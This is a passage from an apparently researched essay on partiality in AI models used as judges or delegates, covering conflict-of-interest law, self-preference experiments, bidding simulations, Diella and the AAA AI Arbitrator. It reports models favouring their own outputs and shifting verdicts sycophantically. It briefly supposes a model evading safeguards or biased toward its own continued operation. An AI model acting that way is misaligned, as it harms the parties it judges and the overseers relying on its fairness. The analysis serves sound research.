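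They also warn that people can use a broad definition selectively. They cite an analysis of experts who stood aside from US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every case led to a decision that favoured industry, and none of the experts had stood aside for supporting a product. If a strong view about AI counted as an interest, a company could similarly try to remove any human reviewer who had criticised its models.

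Bero and Grundy offer three rules of thumb for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest, and each gives a different result for LLM judges. Under one rule, an interest counts as a conflict only if it could in theory be eliminated. A scientist's shares meet this condition because she can sell them, but her training does not because she can't undo it. A model's preference for its own style is like her training, since it comes from how the developer made the model. Its response to its own name is more like the shares, because an operator can leave the name out.

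Another rule is that a conflict of interest pushes in a consistent direction. Sponsorship does this, but a desire for fame doesn't, since both climate scientists and climate-change deniers have become famous. LLM judges consistently favoured GPT-4's product descriptions. But when Yang and colleagues compared 20 models' answers with equally good ones, nine of the models disfavoured their own.

The remaining rule separates money from personal leanings by scope, since a sponsor can distort a whole field while one scientist's leanings affect only the work she is involved in. By that standard, a widely used model belongs with money, because it can decide thousands of cases for different customers with the same leaning each time. Using several models might not help, because the judges in the product experiment had largely the same preferences.

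Bero and Grundy accept that personal relationships, as well as money, can create conflicts of interest, because people typically help their friends and harm their enemies. They note that reviewers usually step aside from grant applications by their own students. So even leading critics of the broad view would say that Ben has a conflict of interest, though they object to treating Clara as if she had one.

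Wiersma and colleagues defend the broad view. They argue that non-financial interests strongly influence behaviour, that prestige may move people more than money does, and that the two are often hard to separate. They also doubt that professional duty always ranks first. They think a doctor may be right to leave routine work for a while when her own distressed child needs her. That argument is less relevant to officials who award contracts or settle disputes, because an official's brother has no claim to a public contract, whereas a doctor's child does have a real claim on her time.

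The two sides disagree about how many human motives to count, and nearly everything they discuss is something a person wants, believes or owes. Premise 1 goes further because it requires only a disposition. The critic's best defence is that conflict-of-interest rules protect people who depend on someone else's judgment, and a losing bidder needs that protection whether or not the official wanted anything.

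### What the law asks of judges

According to Wiersma and colleagues, Marc Rodwin, another critic of the broad view, describes financial conflicts as the only ones the law regulates. Yet *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* reports that he would frame conflicts in terms of incentives or "conflicting loyalties", which include allegiance to a viewpoint and relationships with colleagues. The law on conflicts of interest has extended beyond financial interests at least for English judges.

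Dimes v. Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal (1852) is the classic case of a judge with a financial interest. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had upheld an order in favour of a canal company in which he held shares worth several thousand pounds. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set his decision aside. Lord Browne-Wilkinson (1999) later stressed that it did so without asking whether a reasonable person would have thought Cottenham biased. Cottenham had forgotten that he owned the shares, so they could not have tempted him. The rule that disqualified him must therefore depend only on a judge's position, not on his motive.

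The House extended the rule beyond money in *Regina v. Bow Street Metropolitan Stipendiary Magistrate, ex parte Pinochet Ugarte* (1999), usually called Pinochet (No 2). British police had arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, because Spain wanted to try him for torture and murder. In November 1998 the House of Lords held by three to two that he had no immunity. The human rights group Amnesty International had argued against him at the hearing. Pinochet's lawyers then learned that Lord Hoffmann, one of the three judges in the majority, was an unpaid director and the chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled.

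Nobody claimed that Hoffmann had actually been biased, and neither he nor Amnesty stood to make any money. The House still set the decision aside and ordered a new hearing. Until then, automatic disqualification had applied only to judges who were parties to the case or had money or property at stake. Browne-Wilkinson saw no reason in principle to limit the rule to those judges. He reasoned that if a case concerns a cause and not money, a judge who promotes that cause together with one of the parties is also judging his own cause.

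Lord Goff added that this did not depend on Hoffmann holding any view about Pinochet or having any objective. Hoffmann's interest arose from his office in the charity and the charity's close relationship with Amnesty. Lord Hutton thought that a judge's strong commitment to a cause could shake public confidence as much as a small shareholding.

Pinochet (No 2) therefore supports part of the critic's case, that a judge can have a disqualifying interest without a financial stake or any evidence of a motive. But the ruling is narrow. Browne-Wilkinson called the facts exceptional and said that judges could normally still hear cases involving charities they work with. Hoffmann was disqualified because Amnesty had joined the case to argue for a particular result and he helped to run a closely allied body with the same aim.

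The ruling also concerns a judge's position, while premise 1 concerns a judge's disposition. Hoffmann had the position, and nobody had to show that he was disposed to favour anyone. A language model might have the disposition without holding any office or belonging to any movement. It could also have the position without the disposition. If a company bids for a contract and its own model chooses the winner, the other bidders could object to the link without testing whether the model favours the company.

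English law has a second rule for judges who are disposed to be partial. Browne-Wilkinson gives the example of a judge who is a friend of one party. Such a judge isn't strictly judging his own cause, because the benefit normally goes to someone else. Under the English test at the time, he still had to step down if there was a real danger that he was biased. Australian courts asked whether a fair-minded and informed member of the public would reasonably suspect bias. Ben would fall under this second rule and Anna under the first.

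The law therefore supports a weaker version of premise 1, but not the premise as a definition of "interest". In the weaker version, an official's steady disposition to favour parties because of their link to the official is as good a reason for distrust as an interest would be. This is enough for the critic's practical purpose and does not require treating the disposition as a stake.

### Five questions about the models

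The second premise is a factual claim, and the experiments address five questions relevant to it. The table compares the experiments' findings with what we would expect if a judge favoured parties because they were linked to that judge.

| Question | Expected if the link to the judge matters | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Does the favour follow the self or the style? | The judge prefers its own work to a stranger's work in the same style | Mostly the style, though some judges keep an excess for their own text under controls |
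| Does it move with an assigned name? | It follows whatever the judge takes itself to be | Yes, in older and newer models |
| Does it survive a cost? | It shrinks but does not vanish | Favouritism towards groups shrank; the experiments did not test self-preference this way |
| Does it survive instruction or reasoning? | It persists at least in part | It survived instructions to be neutral, but reasoning removed most group effects |
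| Does it aim at the favoured party's gain? | It stops if winning would harm that party | No direct test |

Ben and Clara differ in whether the partiality is to oneself or to a style. When judges aren't told who wrote a text, most of the evidence points to Clara. Judges favoured the students of their own model without being able to identify them reliably, and they liked other models' product descriptions about as much as their own. Laurito and colleagues think a halo effect from AI prose is the most plausible explanation in some cases, though they allow for others. Even Lehr and colleagues, who argue for a real self-preference, accept that earlier findings could reflect a preference for a style that the model imitates, as a person might imitate an admired author.

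The best evidence for self-interest is that some judges still showed excess self-preference under Roytburg and colleagues' control, but even that could reflect the judges' taste.

People usually cite the effect of an assigned name as evidence against the idea that models have interests, but it is also the strongest evidence for premise 2. When Chae and colleagues labelled work as the judge's own, scores rose, whoever had produced it. Style cannot explain the rise, because the work was the same under both labels. The judges were responding to a stated link with themselves, as premise 1 requires. So the premise is best supported where the prompt names the author or the judge, and weakest in blind judging, which is how researchers usually measure self-preference.

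People often drop a partiality when acting on it requires a sacrifice. Lehr and colleagues remark that someone may feel drawn to an unqualified uncle and still not hire him. In their own experiments, the model lost nothing by favouring its name. In Chen's game, favouring a group lost the model points, and the favouritism shrank. But the points were only numbers in a prompt, so it is unclear whether losing them was a sacrifice for the model at all. A preference that survived a sacrifice would not have to be partiality either, since Clara might pay extra for the prose she likes.

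Telling the models to be neutral hardly reduced the bias in Lehr and colleagues' advice experiments. The bias persisted, but habits and errors can also persist despite instructions. David would keep marking down the correct date however firmly the organisers told him to be fair. Reasoning had a stronger effect in Soffer and colleagues' experiments, where it removed most of the difference between AI and human sources. Those differences look more like quick reactions than settled loyalties, although the arbitrary colour groups still had some effect.

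The question of the favoured party's gain matters most for calling the behaviour self-interest or altruism, since both aim at someone's good. Voting for a text does not show that a model has such an aim. The points that models gave their own group don't show it either, because the models mostly copied the pattern they had just seen or repaid whoever had been generous.

Researchers could test whether a judge favors its own answers out of self-interest by telling it that the developer will withdraw whichever model wrote the winning answer. A self-interested judge would start voting for the rival, while one that only favors its own prose would vote as before. The result would need careful interpretation, because the judge might treat the threat as fiction or imitate a story about what a threatened machine would do.

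Lehr and colleagues raise the possibility that a link between "self" and "good" could bias more capable models towards their own continued operation. Their experiments cannot show this, because they measured word associations and ratings of candidates and products. The researchers also state that their results do not imply sentience, agency or free will.

The evidence therefore supports premise 2 for some models, mainly when the prompt identifies the parties or the judge, but not for language models in general. The critic can conclude that some LLM judges have a disposition that should count against them as an interest would, though the experiments do not show that these judges seek their own good.

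### A preference that one sentence can redirect

A defender of machine officials may still object that an interest must belong to someone. GPT-4o favoured "Kingo", a model that does not exist, when a prompt identified it as Kingo. Nobody could gain from that. A parent would not start favouring a different child after reading a note that the children had swapped places. On this objection, a preference that one sentence can redirect is no one's interest and is closer to a machine setting.

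The critic can answer that the rule of favouring whatever goes by one's own name stays the same even when the target changes. Some human loyalties work like this. A footballer who changes clubs will try to beat his old team the following week, and his new loyalty is real enough to make him unsuitable as a referee. The comparison is limited because the footballer remembers both clubs and has a career that connects them, while GPT-4o in a new conversation has no such memory or career.

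The objection is right that the preference is a poor guide to what a model wants, if it wants anything. But the fact that the preference can be redirected is not a good reason to trust the model as a judge, because whoever writes the prompt can choose whom it favours. Lehr and colleagues describe this as a potential control mechanism. People who write prompts do have financial interests, and some have relatives they may want to favour.

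The losing party's complaint does not depend on the judge's motive or on whether the judge gains. If a seller loses a sale because she wrote her own advertisement and the buyer preferred an AI-written one, she is harmed whether the buyer was loyal to AI, charmed by the writing or mistaken about its quality. Similarly, an employer who never interviews people with Arab-sounding names harms them even if he bears them no ill will and gains nothing.

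Motive still helps predict what a judge will do next. If the organisers of the essay prize hide the authors' names, Ben may look for his pupil's handwriting or ask her what topic she chose. Clara won't look for clues, because she has no aim that hiding the names would block. A model with an actual interest in its own success might find ways around a safeguard, while a model with only a taste would leave it alone. To that extent, the defender is right that a bias is less dangerous than an interest, even if both produce the same verdicts today.

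### Guild, class and nation

Partiality without personal gain is an old problem. A guild inspector might pass a fellow member's poor cloth, a magistrate might believe a gentleman over a servant, and a referee might give his own country the benefit of the doubt, all without expecting a reward. Even if a machine has no relatives to favour, it could still show this kind of partiality, which doesn't depend on money or family ties.

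Models also resemble people in that prestige can outweigh their partiality. Lehr and colleagues cite research in which old people showed less implicit preference for their own age group than young people did for theirs. They see something similar in GPT-4o, which preferred the head of Google to the head of OpenAI even when told it was ChatGPT.

Most of the differences between human and LLM judges make the problem harder. Officials usually know their own nationality and guild, so they can declare them. A professor can withdraw from reviewing her student's grant application because she knows who her students are. LLM judges favoured their "students" without reliably recognising them, so asking them to declare their connections would not have worked.

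Human loyalties also vary from one official to the next, so a person who meets a hostile magistrate in one town may meet a friendly one elsewhere. This doesn't make either magistrate fair, but it limits the damage. When many institutions use the same model, a person the model is biased against may lose everywhere. However, researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times with different labels and measure the difference, which they couldn't do with a magistrate.

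### When a copy of the judge is a party

Suppose Elena, a translator, claims her fee for a manual. An AI agent manages the publisher's contracts and refuses to pay because it considers the manual late. The contract is ambiguous about the deadline, and the evidence is evenly balanced. The two sides have agreed to let an AI delegate decide. The delegate runs on the same model as the agent, and it finds against Elena.

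Any of the four causes could be responsible. If Elena had asked the same model to polish her statement and then won, the likely cause would be taste. If swapping the labels "human" and "copy of you" reversed the verdict, the cause would be partiality. If the delegate had misread a date in the contract, the cause would be error. Showing self-interest would require evidence that the delegate was seeking some good for itself, and that depends on whether the agent counts as part of "itself".

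A human judge who rules for his identical twin is clearly partial to a relative rather than self-interested, because the twin has a separate life and separate finances. Two copies of a model have the same parameters but work on different tasks, and may have no access to each other's work. A copy judging a dispute that involves the other is itself a party if the self is the set of parameters, but at most a very close relative of a party if the self is a single run of the program. Whether its favoritism is self-interest or partiality therefore depends on what counts as the self, which experiments on verdicts cannot determine.

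Elena doesn't need to settle whether partiality without gain is a form of self-interest. In Pinochet (No 2), Browne-Wilkinson refused to treat Hoffmann and Amnesty as the same party because they were legally separate. He disqualified Hoffmann anyway, since the charity Hoffmann chaired and Amnesty were parts of one movement with the same goals. Elena could object to the delegate on similar grounds if it and the agent served the same company. If they shared only a model, she would have to rely on the rule about a real danger of bias, and she would need evidence of how the model behaves.

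The existing evidence does not show that the delegate would favour the agent for being a copy. All eight players in each of Chen's games were copies of one model, but many of them still favoured players who shared their arbitrary group label, so having the same parameters did not make them treat one another alike. A label that identified the agent as an AI might even help Elena, because AI labels counted against literary passages in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

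She would have a reason to object even if the delegate were entirely impartial. The agent has already read the ambiguous clause and decided that the manual was late. A second copy, given the same contract, is likely to read the clause the same way.

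## What partiality would do in a delegate who allocates goods or decides disputes

Losing bidders and litigants care about how often a delegate's partiality changes the result. That depends on how many parties compete, how closely matched they are, and how many decisions the same delegate makes, so a bias that looks negligible in one score can decide most of the awards.

### A hundred bids for ten contracts

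Suppose 100 firms bid for ten identical contracts. The bids are equally good, and a language model wrote half of them. An AI delegate scores each bid out of 100 and awards the contracts to the ten highest scorers. Random error spreads its scores in a bell curve around 70 with a standard deviation of 4 points, so about two-thirds fall between 66 and 74. The delegate also adds 2 points to every AI-written bid.

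The lowest winning score, *t*, has to leave ten winners on average:

50 × P(human-written bid scores above *t*) + 50 × P(AI-written bid scores above *t*) = 10

The cutoff score is about 76.3. A human-written bid has a 5.8% chance of scoring that high, and an AI-written bid has a 14.2% chance. On average, the judge would therefore award 7.1 contracts to AI-written bids and 2.9 to human-written ones, where a fair judge would average five for each.

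The bonus has such a large effect because the winners come from the top of the score distribution, where there are few bids. AI-written bids would win about 30 of 50 contracts, or 60%, but if there were only one contract, an AI-written bid would win it 78% of the time.

The spread of the scores matters too:

| Standard deviation of scores | Contracts for AI-written bids | Contracts for human-written bids |
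|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 points | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 points | 5.9 | 4.1 |

When the bids are equally good, a more consistent judge divides the contracts less equally, because random variation in its scores outweighs the bonus less often. If the bids differed in quality, their scores would be more spread out and the bonus would decide fewer contracts.

Two points is a modest assumption. This delegate would choose an AI-written bid over an equally good human-written one 64% of the time. The models that Laurito and colleagues tested chose items described by GPT-4 between 70% and 89% of the time, although part of that preference may be because GPT-4 wrote better descriptions.

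### Why copies do not correct one another

A public body might hope to even out a judge's errors by appointing a panel and averaging its scores. How well this works depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. If *σ* is the standard deviation of one judge's errors, *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation between any two judges' errors, then:

standard deviation of the panel's average error = *σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

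For four judges, each with a *σ* of 4 points, the standard deviation of their average is 2 points if their errors are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), 3.2 if the correlation is 0.5, and 4 if they always make the same errors (*ρ* = 1).

Human judges' biases can also cancel. Suppose each member of a four-person panel is equally likely to favour AI-written or human-written bids by 2 points, and the panel averages its members' scores. Out of 16 panels, on average, six will favour neither side, eight will favour one side by 1 point, and two will favour one side by the full 2 points. Over many panels, neither kind of bid gains an overall advantage.

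Four copies of one model would all add the same 2 points, so averaging their scores would not remove the bonus. If the copies' random errors are unrelated, averaging reduces their spread to 2 points but leaves the bonus unchanged. The panel is then less fair than a single copy, and AI-written bids win 8.7 contracts. If the copies also share their random errors, the panel decides exactly as one copy would. People who share a prejudice have the same problem, so a human panel has an advantage only to the extent that its members' biases differ.

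Shared errors can also make the same firms lose at every institution. In a hypothetical case, ten agencies each award ten contracts among the same 100 bids. If their scores are independent but include the same bonus for AI-written bids, a firm with a human-written bid has a 55% chance of winning no contracts. If all ten agencies use copies of one model that give identical scores, the same ten firms win at every agency and that chance rises to 94%, even though the number of contracts is the same.

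When many decision-makers rely on one system, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far different models make the same mistakes, and simulates a labour market in which employers screen résumés with the same model or different ones. It cites research by Kleinberg and Raghavan, among others, on how monoculture can harm employers too. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) extends this work to discrimination, linking correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring. Using models from several developers may not help much, since they largely favour the same kinds of prose.

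### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's Diella is the best-known AI system with a title that implies such power. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported in 2025 that Prime Minister Edi Rama wanted Diella to manage and award all public tenders, but that the government had not explained how people would supervise it or prevent its manipulation. According to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, Rama called Diella "transparent, incorruptible, and constitutional", while the opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional.

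Diella decides much less than the announcement promised. It began as a virtual assistant that helped people get documents from the e-Albania website, and MIR Online notes that the government will not delegate procurement to it alone. In the Media and Information Agency's undated announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, which suggests AI was not yet in regular use there. Diella later presented the government's new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Under that model, people would still make the decisions.

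At the same presentation, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, and that it would not be closed off on Diella's screen, as early claims about the plan had suggested.

The people behind Diella face accusations beyond the tender-rigging case against the heads of the agency that built it. 24 ore's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency was also under investigation for cooperating with a criminal group. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Even if true, these accusations against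 officials would not be evidence that the model is partial.

No test of Diella's partiality appears to have been made public. The manual checks Rama promised would help catch forged documents and missing pages. They would help less if Diella gave higher scores to a certain style of writing, because every score could look reasonable even to a losing firm that read the whole file.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

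Arbitration is a private alternative to a court case, in which the parties agree to let a third person decide. In September 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) launched an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes. It is much more involved in decisions than Diella, because it drafts the award.

Mondaq's *International Arbitration* describes the AI arbitrator as an option for low-value, two-party disputes that it can settle from documents without witnesses. Both sides must agree to use it, or the case goes to a human arbitrator. AAA-ICDR built the system with QuantumBlack, part of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction arbitration awards. The organization plans to extend the service to other industries and larger claims.

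National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes AAA-ICDR's procedure. The parties upload their arguments and evidence, the system summarises them, and the parties check the summary and comment on it. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and comments, then confirms the structure for the system's legal analysis. The system drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. AAA-ICDR's early tests suggest savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time compared with conventional documents-only arbitration. Those figures do not measure whether the drafts favour one kind of party.

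The protection that human review gives depends on how thorough the review is. The reviewer may rewrite any part of the draft, but according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, AAA had not published firm guidance on how deeply the reviewer must examine the submissions. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er warns that reviewers could end up passively endorsing the drafts. He also points out that 1,500 past awards contain the biases of the people who wrote them.

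A careful reviewer should notice if the system misreads a date or overlooks a clause. A slight preference for one side's writing would be harder to catch, because it makes the most difference in close cases, where an award to either side can look sound.

### How models respond to legal argument

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how model judges respond to advocacy. It tests how often the quality of the advocate decides a hard case, using 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments for both sides of every case.

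In each trial, a model acting as judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different models acting as advocates, and decided who should win. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would win half its cases if arguments made no difference. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on which of 20 judge set-ups decided. In each judge's most uneven pairing, the figure ranged from 63% to over 90%. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model had the highest figure, and the larger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had figures between about 66% and 79%.

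A good judge should respond to good arguments, so these figures alone do not show a fault. They would be more troubling if the judges responded to presentation instead of law. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If weaker advocates lost because they had missed important points, the summary should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed slightly in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount. In eight further tests, an advocate with the summary argued against the same model without it. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight, but usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore has some effect, though a capable model may also choose and organise the same points better.

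Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so the comparison is rough. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the model judges respond to some features that the graduates did not consider important.

Reversing the order of the arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 also changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of cases, depending on the judge. Judges from the Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 families were among the most stable, with changes in 11% to 18% of cases. All three developers have since released newer models.

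Because models wrote all the arguments, the experiment does not show whether a model judge prefers AI-written arguments to a lawyer's. Two other studies cover only part of that question, because their readers were human. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) had people assess legal drafts, and they praised human lawyers for strategic framing and attention to detail that Claude 3 lacked. It also describes an earlier study in which AI-written complaints were nearly as convincing as lawyers'. If model judges preferred the AI drafts, the difference between their judgments and these readers' would measure their bias.

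*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) examined a job closer to Diella's by giving GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik the exam that Poland sets for members of its National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, where candidates draft a judgment. When a model graded the exam, its marks often differed from those of the official committee. This is a reason not to trust a model's opinion of AI-written legal work, but it doesn't show that models prefer such work, because a model could be just as unreliable when it grades human candidates.

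Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which model judges choose between a lawyer's pleadings and AI-drafted ones in the same case. The results for products and résumés are a reason to expect some preference for the AI drafts, but they may not carry over, because lawyers write for a living and many of the résumé writers did not.

### Three connections between a party and the judge

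When a language model judges a dispute, a party may have used the same model to write its case, may itself be an AI agent, or may be the company that developed the model. The evidence for bias toward each kind of party is different, and evidence of one bias is not evidence of the others.

Researchers have most often studied what happens when a party writes with the judge's own model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that hiding the names of the models that wrote medical answers removed only about 8% of the judges' apparent preference for their own, so a party can benefit without revealing which model it used. But the advantage of using that exact model may be small. Żatuchin calculated that the product, paper and film experiments would have had a 97% chance of detecting an own-model advantage of 5 points, and they did not detect one. Writing with a related model may also help. According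 to Żatuchin's review, Awuni and colleagues excluded each judge's own texts and still found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for models from the same family.

A party would probably gain more by using a capable model than by guessing which model the judge runs on. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, a litigant using GPT-4o against one using GPT-5.1 was at a serious disadvantage before most judges. The fee for a leading model would then work as a "gate tax" on justice. Suttle and Lillis measured how much the choice of advocate matters, not whether a judge favours its own model. But three of the four advocates also served as judges, so the same data could help to show whether judges do this.

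When an AI agent is a party, the relevant evidence comes from experiments with identity labels, and it is mixed. Models followed wrong answers from AI assistants more often than wrong answers from people, but rated literary passages lower when the label named an AI as the author. Laurito and colleagues describe their results as a sign that models would favour AI agents as trading partners, but their experiments varied only the writing, and no AI agent was a party. An agent's written case might benefit from its style and suffer from its label, and no one appears to have measured the combined effect in a dispute.

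There is even less evidence on disputes involving the judge's developer. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI in the word-pairing task when told that it was ChatGPT, and models tend to recommend their own developer's assistant, though not its other products. Neither task involved a legal claim, such as a customer suing the developer over an unpaid refund. Researchers could easily test for bias in such cases by changing only the company's name in a claim.

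English law would not necessarily require such a test, because a judge's position can disqualify them without proof of bias. *Arbitration* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, explains that AAA's system checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a human arbitrator. Dechert mentions no similar check for the model, which writes the first draft.

### Compared with a bribed official

A biased delegate could award a contract to the same firm as a bribed official would, but the two are corruptible in different ways.

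| | Bribed official | Partial AI delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The official and whoever paid | The favoured party, and perhaps companies that sell writing models |
| Whether a party can exploit the bias without the judge's knowledge | No, because the official must accept the bribe | Yes, by writing in a way the judge favours |
| Whether anyone can measure it in advance | Rarely | Yes, by repeating a case with one detail changed |
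| Whether the loser can detect it | Sometimes, from payments, witnesses or a plainly worse winner | Seldom from a single decision |

A firm can exploit a model's bias toward AI-written text without an accomplice, whereas bribery takes at least two people, either of whom may later confess. The firm may not even know it is exploiting the bias, because it may only have asked a chatbot to improve its bid, which most people would consider ordinary preparation.

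In Suttle and Lillis's trials, Qwen3 8B in its reasoning mode sided 59% of the time with the party that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro, with a small reasoning budget, did so only 43% of the time. A lawyer who knew which model was judging could lengthen or shorten a submission accordingly. Lawyers already receive advice of this kind, although Dechert's is harmless enough. It recommends clear headings, well-ordered exhibits and concise statements to make submissions easier for AI to read.

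Dechert also describes AAA's Resolution Simulator, which lets a single party try out its case using the same AI reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. It is meant to help people predict a result before they start a dispute. But if it allows repeated runs, a party could submit ten versions of the same argument and keep the one that did best. A human arbitrator would notice a party doing this.

The procedure can also make a delegate's decisions easier to influence. With a larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its original verdict in 11% of trials when it read the case afresh with an argument for the other side, and in 55% when researchers showed it that verdict and then gave the same kind of argument as a user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, and note that presenting both sides together largely neutralises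 it. A delegate that announced a provisional decision and let only the loser respond would be easy to sway.

A firm that loses to a biased judge has little evidence of the bias. In the bidding example, a fair judge would give seven or more of the ten contracts to AI-written bids in about 16% of rounds, so one lopsided round does not prove bias. If AI-written bids won 71 of 100 contracts over ten rounds, the result would be very unlikely to be chance. But to count those wins, a losing firm would need to know which of its rivals had used AI, and their bids may not reveal it. The judge's stated reasons may not help either, since models justify opposite verdicts with equal ease.

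### The case for a bias that someone has measured

A defender of AI delegates can reply that people are partial too, and that nobody can measure a particular official's bias before appointing him. An official may behave better than usual if he knows he is being observed, and he will remember a case if he sees it twice. A model can be tested many times, and Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials in their main experiment. If a city knew that its delegate added 2 points to AI-written bids, it could decide whether that was tolerable, publish the figure and compare it with another model's. That bias may well be preferable to an unknown one that could be 1 point or 10.

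Researchers have measured favouritism in groups of people. Laurito and colleagues cite many experiments like the Swedish one, which used matching job applications under different names. These experiments are sound evidence that employers respond unfairly to signs of a person's identity. The split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used show that competent judges disagree about hard cases, but not that any of the judges was partial.

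The reply is weaker at scale, because a small bias shared by many offices can change more awards than one corrupt official. Suppose ten offices each run the tender described above. If one official in ten sells all his contracts and the rest are fair, at most ten contracts out of 100 go to firms that paid for them. If all ten offices use the delegate with the 2-point bonus, about 21 contracts move from human-written bids to AI-written ones.

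The number of awards affected does not measure the harm, however. A bribed official may choose a firm that charges double or builds a bridge badly, which harms the public. In the bidding example, all the bids are equally good, so the public loses nothing and the harm falls on the firms that wrote their own bids. A city might reasonably prefer the delegate to officials who take bribes, but the delegate would be less fair than honest officials with varied tastes.

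Measurement is also an advantage only if someone does it and the result still applies to the model in use. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis could test how it responded to a change in the order of the arguments, so they had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro and rerun the original prompts to make the comparison valid. A city would likewise have to rerun its tests each time its supplier replaced the model.

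## Ways to reduce or contain the bias

The best way to reduce a judge's bias depends on the cause. Removing author labels helps only if the judge responds to them, and it doesn't correct a preference for a certain style. Remedies can also damage fair verdicts. A judge that chooses at random favours nobody, so a smaller bias is an improvement only if the judge can still recognise better work.

### Removing labels and names

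Bias caused by authorship labels is the easiest to remove, because an operator can delete the labels. In the test by Chae and colleagues, leaving out the "own" and "other" labels would have removed almost all of the bias, because actual authorship hardly affected the scores.

The operator has to remove the author labels from every text. Chae and colleagues cite a study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges ranked work labelled as an expert's first, then a human's, then a language model's, and work by unknown authors last. If a tender website named authors for only some bids, the missing names could count against the other bidders.

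Hiding a party's identity is harder when that party is an AI. The delegate can read about "Party A" and "Party B", but if the file records that Party A answered 400 emails in a minute, the delegate can tell that Party A is an AI. Leaving the judge's own name out of the system prompt has a similar limit, since recent models can usually identify their own model family without it.

### Telling the judge to ignore authorship

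Xu and colleagues tried two remedies in their hiring study. In the first, they used the system prompt to instruct the judge not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote the résumés, and to focus only on content quality. In the second, they took a majority vote among the judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The table shows how much more often each judge chose its own summary than the applicant's, in percentage points, after adjustment for measurable differences between the texts.

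| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction had a large effect on only one of the three judges, Llama. GPT-4o still had a gap of 61 points, so it would choose its own summary over an equally good one by the applicant about 80% of the time. The paper concludes that both remedies cut the bias by more than half, but the instruction did so only for Llama.

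Instructions to be neutral mostly failed in Lehr and colleagues' word-pairing task. But GPT-4o, the only model tested in both this task and the hiring study, lost about a quarter of its preference in each, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Their results differ mainly because Llama's preference fell sharply with the hiring instruction, while Gemini's did not change with the instruction to be neutral.

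Differences between the tasks may explain part of that contrast. The hiring instruction specified exactly what the judge should ignore and what it should look at instead. In Lehr and colleagues' word-sorting task, the judge had to sort words between two names, so it had no content to assess, and the prompt still identified which name was its own. But their advice tasks did have content, and asking for neutrality changed little there either. A general request to be fair may be weaker than an instruction to ignore a particular cue. Nobody seems to have tried both wordings on the same task.

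Warning a judge about its bias may not help. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reminded Llama 3.1 8B that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, but told it to choose its own summary if that was objectively better. The reminder changed none of the votes the model wrongly gave itself. It also reportedly reversed every vote the model rightly gave itself, a result so odd that the comparison deserves little weight.

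Asking the judge to reason first doesn't reliably reduce the bias. Reasoning removed most of the group effects in Soffer and colleagues' experiments, but Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence that it reduces self-preference once they controlled for the judge's general ability. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes raised the bias slightly.

### Disguising the author

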